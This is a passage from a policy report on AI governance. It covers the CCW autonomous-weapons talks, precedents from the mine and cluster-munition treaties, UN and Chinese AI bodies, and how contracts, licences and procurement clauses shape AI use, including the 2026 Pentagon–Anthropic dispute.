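| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" |
| November 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

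The early history comes from Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the 2021 and 2023 wording from United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025). An "instrument" can be a binding treaty or a political declaration. The Dutch government, whose ambassador chaired the expert group, called the 2023 wording "a carefully crafted formula". The wording had to suit both states that wanted a treaty and states that did not.

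The number of states in favour of moving on to negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, after a group of African states and others joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a ban, counted 66 CCW parties among the supporters.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting at the United Nations. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who supports binding rules and covers the talks closely, calls the report "heavily watered-down" by American and Russian edits.

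### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference, held every five years or so, began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted just under 100 supporting states. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. If all 98 were CCW parties, they made up 77% of the parties. A proposal with that much support would pass both of ISO's voting tests even if every other party voted against it.

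The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law, the law that protects civilians and limits how armies fight, already covers these weapons. Most governments replied that its authors had not had automated targeting in mind. Løvold's account shows how the proposal shrank:

| When | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
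| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates could explain |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
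| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Even the 2:00 version left open whether the result would be binding. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind.

### What states have promised to do by 2028

The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will then decide. Any state can block a clause during the drafting or the whole text at the end. If the parties adopt a protocol, each state can still decline to join it. No one has to stop building or using autonomous weapons while the talks continue.

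*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result "a significant step forward". The new mandate is a small advance, since it is for a whole instrument and includes a date, while the 2023 mandate was for a list of elements. But it uses the same verb, "elaborate", that the parties used in 2021, and the states that opposed a treaty then can oppose one in 2028 on the same terms.

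The venue caused part of this failure. Most CCW parties that took a public position wanted to negotiate, and they could have started in a conference that made decisions by vote. But no venue could have made Russia or the United States accept the result. Supporters therefore have to decide whether a treaty without those two countries is worth having, and two earlier treaties offer some evidence.

### Leaving the forum: mines and cluster munitions

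In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban within about a year. They finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, at a conference that could decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States attended and asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, but withdrew when the others refused.

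The same thing happened with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The CCW's member states could not agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban, so Norway started a separate process the next year.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| From the invitation to an agreed text | 11 months | 15 months |
| Entry into force | March 1999 | August 2010 |
| Parties in 2026 | About 160 | About 110 |
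| Never joined | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | The same six, and Ukraine |
| Stocks destroyed by parties | More than 55 million mines | All the stocks they had declared |
| Recent departures | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland | Lithuania |

The mine treaty had a large effect, even on countries that never joined. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and only about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, although clearance work and the end of several wars also contributed. The United States never joined, but it stopped making the mines and hardly used them for three decades.

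The cluster munitions ban also affected an American company. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop producing them, after campaigners had spent years pressing banks and pension funds to sell their shares in such companies.

War has undone some of this. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022, and recorded casualties worldwide were above 5,700 in 2023. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in late 2024. The five countries that left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 are all close to Russia and argued that they could not give up a weapon Russia uses freely.

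Moving also made it easier to block a weaker agreement, a benefit that campaigners rarely mention. In 2011 the United States and other large producers proposed a CCW protocol that would have regulated cluster munitions but allowed many of them. About 50 states, most of them supporters of the stricter ban, blocked it. The consensus rule gave them a veto too, and they could use it freely because they already had their own treaty.

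### Does a treaty without the military powers bind the wrong states?

Critics of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons argue that it would bind countries that were not going to build many of them and leave the main producers free. Countries' withdrawals from the mine treaty support this argument. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a country that feels threatened will not keep restraining itself if others do not.

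Supporters can answer that the mine treaty influenced producers who stayed outside it, through public disgust, allies' refusal to take part in joint operations that used mines, and pressure from investors. That worked partly because armies already doubted that mines were worth the trouble, whereas their interest in autonomous weapons is growing. Autonomous weapons are also harder to recognise than mines, which inspectors can count in a warehouse. The same drone can fly with or without a human choosing its targets, and the difference may be a software setting that nobody outside the army can see. Willing states that signed a treaty would therefore struggle to detect breaches even among themselves.

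This makes a ban on a whole class of weapons less promising than it was for mines. Narrower rules on how armies use the weapons might work better, such as a ban on machines that target people or a duty to record who authorised each attack. Investigators could at least check after an incident whether armies had followed some of those rules. Contracts are another option, and some AI companies already use them to forbid customers to use their models in weapons.

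The UN General Assembly is the most obvious place to go next because it decides by vote. It has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons by wide margins, 152 to 4 in December 2023 and 166 to 3 a year later. Another passed at committee stage in November 2025 by 156 to 5. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. These resolutions call for reports, consultations and faster work in Geneva. They are not binding, so a yes vote commits a government to very little, and the number of yes votes is a poor guide to how many states would ratify a ban.

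The Assembly can also adopt treaties, however. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia has stayed out, and the United States signed it but never ratified it.

That case suggests a better plan for autonomous weapons than waiting for Russia or starting with a small group of states. The UN General Assembly could call a negotiating conference that every state may attend and none can veto. Russia and the United States could argue for softer wording but could not stop the others, and they could join the treaty later. They might boycott the conference, as the nuclear-armed states did with the Assembly's 2017 talks on a nuclear weapons ban. None of those states has joined that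 treaty. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. The evidence supports him, provided that those states expect only to influence the big powers, not to make them obey.

### The UN panel and dialogue

Civilian AI also has new international venues, and none of them has added a rule so far. Two of them are the panel and the dialogue that the General Assembly set up in August 2025, both of which exclude military uses of AI:

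- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They write a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and the Assembly told them not to prescribe policy.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to all UN members, with companies, academics and campaigners taking part. The Assembly scheduled the first one for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. The dialogue leads to a summary by its co-chairs, so governments do not have to agree on a text.

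The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and American officials objected that the UN should not govern AI. A panel without power can still be useful. The UN's climate panel cannot order anyone to cut emissions, but its reports gave climate negotiators agreed facts to argue from. AI changes faster than the climate, so a yearly report may be out of date by the time governments discuss it.

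### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The signatories included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua. The United States is not a member.

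The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he told the conference that opened the next day that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. The agreement has the broad stated aims of making AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua did not report any power to write binding rules, inspect anyone or settle disputes.

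Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with 14 other AI bodies and agreements shortly before the signing. They scored each on whether it had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership:

| | Who can join | Machinery in place, out of 5 | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as planned in June 2026 | Any state | 1 | Development and sovereignty |
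| UN panel and dialogue | Any state | 3 | Balanced |
| Council of Europe convention | States that share its values | 4 | Rights and safety |
| EU AI Act | EU members | 5 | Rights and safety |

The score for WAICO is too low, because it now has a founding agreement and a list of members. The researchers also had to compare China's announcements with other bodies' finished legal texts, and announcements tend to be vaguer and more generous. Several of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but they say openly that WAICO had settled little and had not yet determined who pays or who decides.

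Their main finding is plausible. Any state can join WAICO, and it offers poorer countries help getting access to AI, while most Western-led bodies select members by shared values and concentrate on risk. This is attractive to governments that the OECD or the G7 has never consulted. WAICO also lets China build a following outside the venues where it has less say. This is a form of regime shifting in which the dissatisfied state builds the new venue itself.

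WAICO could influence rules without formal power to make them, as the ITU does when governments adopt its standards as policy. By training officials and helping countries set up AI systems, it could spread Chinese formats, such as China's mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content. Members would not have to accept these formats, but replacing one that a country's systems already use is expensive.

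## Contracts, licences and procurement terms

Two parties can set rules by contract without the years and the many governments that a treaty requires. Their rules can cover subjects that legislators and diplomats have avoided, including what an army may do with a language model.

### What a contract can enforce

If a publisher licenses its articles to an AI company for search only and the company trains on them, the publisher can sue. A court would normally award enough money to leave the publisher as well off as if the company had kept its promise, and a judge may also order the company to stop.

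A contract does not bind outsiders, and it generally gives them no right to sue. If someone breaks an image generator's terms by making a fake nude picture of a classmate, the developer can close the account, but the classmate cannot enforce the terms herself and has to rely on other laws. Some countries let an outsider sue over a promise meant to benefit her, but company lawyers usually add a clause ruling this out.

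Contracts also work poorly against breaches that are hard to detect, because only a fine far larger than the gain can deter them. A legislature can set such a fine, but American courts treat an agreed sum far above a reasonable estimate of the loss as a penalty and will not enforce it. Careful parties therefore bargain for the right to audit each other and to end the deal immediately.

### Usage policies

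A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with a developer's model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) applied to anyone who used the company's products, so one company could write rules for users in many countries.

The developer can enforce this kind of contract without a court, because the model usually runs on computers the developer can monitor. Software scans requests and answers, and the developer can block a request or close an account. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude and told WIRED that OpenAI's staff had used its coding tools in breach of its terms. Those terms protect Anthropic from competitors, so a developer can use this power for commercial reasons as well as for safety.

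A developer can also change its policy at any time. Anthropic's latest version took effect on 12 November 2026. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents, this version clarifies that the prohibitions do not exclude any entire industry.

### Licences for open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. These developers may attach a licence that restricts the model's use. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, forbids military uses. The Responsible AI Licenses that some research groups use also require anyone who passes a model on to include the same restrictions.

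The developer has almost no way to detect a licence breach on somebody else's computer. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had published a paper describing a military chatbot they had built on a Llama model. Meta said it had not authorised this use, but it could not take the model back. Days later Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

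The licence becomes harder to enforce once people copy the weights. If someone uploads a copy without the terms, the next person to download it has not agreed to them. The developer can still try to sue for copyright infringement, but it is unclear whether copyright protects weights, since an automatic process rather than a human author determines the numbers. Anyone who dislikes the restrictions can also choose a different model. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which puts no limits on use.

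### Content licences and machine-readable prices

Publishers sell AI companies permission to use their work. In May 2024 OpenAI signed a deal with News Corp that News Corp's Wall Street Journal valued at up to $250 million or more over five years. A contract like this can settle questions that a preference signal leaves open, such as whether a chatbot may quote an article and how it must credit the source. The publisher can bargain for usage reports and audits, and it can stop supplying content if the company breaks the terms. But it cannot take back what a model has already learned, so a good contract also has to cover what happens to trained models when the deal ends.

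Small publishers rarely get such deals, because negotiating one costs more than their articles would earn. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is an attempt to give them standard terms. A simplified version of the file that a site's robots.txt points to looks like this:

```
<rsl xmlns="https://rslstandard.org/rsl">
  <content url="/articles/">
    <license>
      <permits type="usage">ai-input</permits>
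      <payment type="crawl">
        <amount currency="USD">0.01</amount>
      </payment>
    </license>
  </content>
</rsl>
```

Under the terms in the file, AI services may use the articles when answering questions for one cent per fetch, so fetching a million articles would cost $10,000. RSL's founders also set up a non-profit to negotiate for many publishers at once, much as music societies collect royalties for songwriters.

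A crawler that takes the articles without paying has not clearly accepted the offer. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a US appeals court held Verio to the terms of Register.com's database because Verio kept querying it with automated software after learning the terms. In 2024, however, a federal judge in California dismissed X's contract claims against a firm that scraped public posts, partly because X was using its terms to create something like a private copyright system.

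RSL therefore depends on companies such as Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which deliver web pages for millions of sites. They support the format and can turn away crawlers that have no licence. When version 1.0 came out in December 2025, no leading AI developer had publicly agreed to pay under it. The signal that four AI companies backed in October 2026 does not let a site state a price.

### Government purchasing clauses

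Government contracts have a stronger remedy than private ones. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes the US government triple damages. An insider can bring the case and keep a share of the money, which helps expose violations. In 2025 the defence company Raytheon and a successor business paid $8.4 million to settle a case over cybersecurity duties brought by a former employee.

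| Type of contract | Who can detect a breach | Main remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer, if it can monitor the model | Blocking requests or closing the account | The developer can change the rules alone |
| Open-weight licence | Almost nobody | A lawsuit | Copies may reach people who never agreed |
| Content licence | The publisher, through audits and reports | Ending access, damages | The model keeps what it learned |
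| Government purchase | Officials, auditors and insiders | Ending the contract, triple damages for false claims | Each new government can change the terms |

In these cases, the buyer wants the supplier to meet a rule. In 2026, the US military and an AI company supplying it clashed over a rule that the company wanted to impose on the military.

### The Pentagon rejects two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave the public, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, accepted those terms at first.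 In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that similar wording be added to every Department contract for buying AI services.

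Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He threatened to label it a security risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

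### What the government did next

The government could have stopped buying Claude, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had offered to help it change supplier. Instead it took much broader measures:

- On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out.
- Hegseth announced the same day that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. A government lawyer later conceded that this statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) records.
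- On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that the government had never publicly given to an American company. The Department told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Department's case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which media reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

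Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, so asking the contractor was one of the few ways it could learn about a possible breach. The Department treated the question as evidence of a threat, which is a problem for anyone who wants contracts to limit military AI.

The measures also damaged Anthropic's non-military business. More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company with concerns, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled within days. Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal label, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording, saying he thought the two sides were "very close here".

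### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
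| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Latest position | Label set aside, with appeals likely | Label in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found no evidence that Anthropic could access a model once the Department had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

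In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the other label, citing the ongoing military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's September ruling at length. The majority held that the broader law does not require a bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

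That reasoning could apply widely, because every AI company shapes its models through training and most have terms of use. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law required deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority answered that Congress wrote the law broadly, but its ruling means that a supplier that openly insists on its terms can be treated in law like a saboteur.

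On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree. Until a court decides otherwise, Claude stays out of the Department's supply chain. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

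### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added more on 2 March:

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with data bought from companies |
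| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or Department policy requires human control |
| What the supplier can see | Nothing directly | Use passes through OpenAI's own filters in the cloud, with cleared staff involved |
| Remedy | Ordinary contract law | Ordinary contract law, including ending the deal |

Anthropic had the stricter ban on weapons, but OpenAI had better means of detecting a breach. OpenAI's weapons clause forbids little that the Department's own rules allow. OpenAI says its contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording supports this for weapons testing, where it cites a directive by date, but less clearly for the clause on human control. The company relies more on running its models only in the cloud, because it expects fully autonomous weapons to need a model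 on the device itself.

Outsiders cannot check any of this. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI offered no proof that the Department would respect the company's limits. On 1 May the Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to use their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". In a letter that July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked for the full contracts and complained that the Department had released almost no details. A norm in a secret contract can bind its signatories, but other companies cannot copy it and the public cannot tell whether anyone has broken it.

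### Who should decide?

The government's main argument is that voters can remove a president and judges can stop an unlawful order, whereas Amodei was never elected. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never have a "veto power" over the Department. Michael claimed that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception, which no commander would want to do in a battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that letting the company keep control over lawful uses of an essential system creates too much uncertainty.

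Anthropic mainly argues that a supplier knows how its product fails and need not sell it for a job it cannot do safely. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) agreed that operational decisions belong to the military and described the two exceptions as limits on broad types of use. Existing law would not have set the same limits. Warren notes that no US law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that the Department buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information. Governments meeting in Geneva have not agreed to ban lethal autonomous weapons either.

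The two positions conflict less than the dispute suggests. Everyone in the case, including Anthropic, agreed that the Department may choose another supplier. A company's right to refuse does not give it a veto as long as the buyer can go elsewhere, and the Department soon had eight other suppliers. The government's point is stronger where the military already depends on a system and cannot replace it quickly. A long notice period and a duty to help with the switch would solve most of that problem, and Anthropic had offered help and continued service during the transition.

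Anthropic's refusal affected which model the Department used more than what the Department could do. Contracts alone could impose a ban on the military only if every capable supplier insisted on it, and each supplier would gain by being the only one that didn't. An agreement among suppliers to insist could raise the same antitrust problem as a joint slowdown. Congress is the better venue for these two limits because it could bind the Department whichever model the Department bought.

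### How card companies made a standard stick

Contracts can still spread a norm across an industry when one group of companies controls something that everyone needs. In December 2004 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB agreed on a common security standard for anyone who handles card payments, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It has 12 main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over public networks and testing security regularly. No legislature wrote it. It reaches a shop like this:

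1. The card network's rules require each bank that processes payments for shops to make those shops comply.
2. The bank puts that duty in its contract with the shop.
3. The shop proves its compliance every year. Shops with more than 6 million Visa payments a year need a full assessment, while most smaller ones fill in a questionnaire.
4. If a shop falls short or loses card data, the network charges the bank, and the bank recovers the money from the shop.

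Visa can punish a shop with which it has no contract by charging the shop's banks. After hackers stole card data from the shoe retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's banks more than $13 million, and the banks collected it from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa, arguing among other things that the charges were unenforceable penalties. Card networks can also detect security failures unusually well. When thieves use stolen cards, banks can look for a shop where all the cardholders paid, which often reveals where the theft happened.

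Fines seem to have worked, at least for the largest merchants. In December 2006 Visa announced fines of up to $25,000 a month on banks whose biggest merchants had not proved their compliance. The share of these merchants that had proved it rose from under half to 77% by the end of 2007. Visa also offered banks $20 million in rewards, so the fines may not explain the whole increase.

Keeping companies compliant between assessments has been harder. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that 55% were fully compliant at an interim check in 2016, 28% in 2019 and 43% in 2020. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and two months later hackers began stealing 40 million card numbers from it. Even so, the standard gave shops a baseline that legislators could build on, and Nevada passed a law requiring businesses that accept cards to comply with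 it.

### Could cloud providers or insurers do this for AI?

Cloud providers look most like the card networks. Most AI companies rent computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose terms already forbid some uses. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so a contract limited a military's surveillance in this case. But journalists found the breach, not Microsoft, because the company promises not to look at its customers' content.

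Cloud providers have less reason to be strict with their customers than card networks and banks do. Card networks and banks lose money and trust when a careless shop leaks card numbers, while a cloud provider earns money from a careless AI developer and rarely pays for the harm. The biggest providers have also invested billions in leading developers. Providers could more easily enforce a rule that protects them too, such as requiring large customers to secure model weights against theft.

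Insurers pay for the harm they cover, so they have a reason to check that AI systems are safe. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, and companies that pass an outside audit against it can get insurance. Other insurers have moved away from covering AI, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding harm from generative AI. Insurers have less influence than card networks because few companies have to buy AI insurance, while hardly any shop can refuse cards. They could become much more influential if large customers or a statute required AI suppliers to be insured, but a catastrophe would still cost more than any insurer could pay.

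### Public buyers already try

Public buyers have the most leverage, and some already use it to spread rules. Since November 2025 the Pentagon has been phasing in a cybersecurity certification system for its contractors that is much like PCI DSS. The EU publishes voluntary model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, covering risk management, data quality and human oversight.

The most ambitious attempt to set AI norms through procurement is a draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for US federal agencies. The GSA published the draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic. It would have overridden conflicting terms from AI providers and affected companies that never sign a contract with the government, as the law firm Jenner & Block pointed out, much as card rules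 reach shops through their banks. It would also have let the government use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", extending the Pentagon's position to civilian agencies.

In June the GSA replaced the draft with a narrower one focused on protecting government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version drops the sweeping licence and requires the government to give written notice and a chance to fix problems before ending a contract for breach. It also replaces a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for models from American companies. The clause was still a proposal in August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) gave contractors' views.

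The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause has spread much faster than PCI DSS, which took years to reach most large shops. Hegseth ordered the wording in January, and by 1 May eight companies had accepted a version of it. The Pentagon used its buying power to remove suppliers' limits on use, but a later administration could use the same power to require safety tests or ban certain uses. The administration after that could remove those requirements just as quickly.
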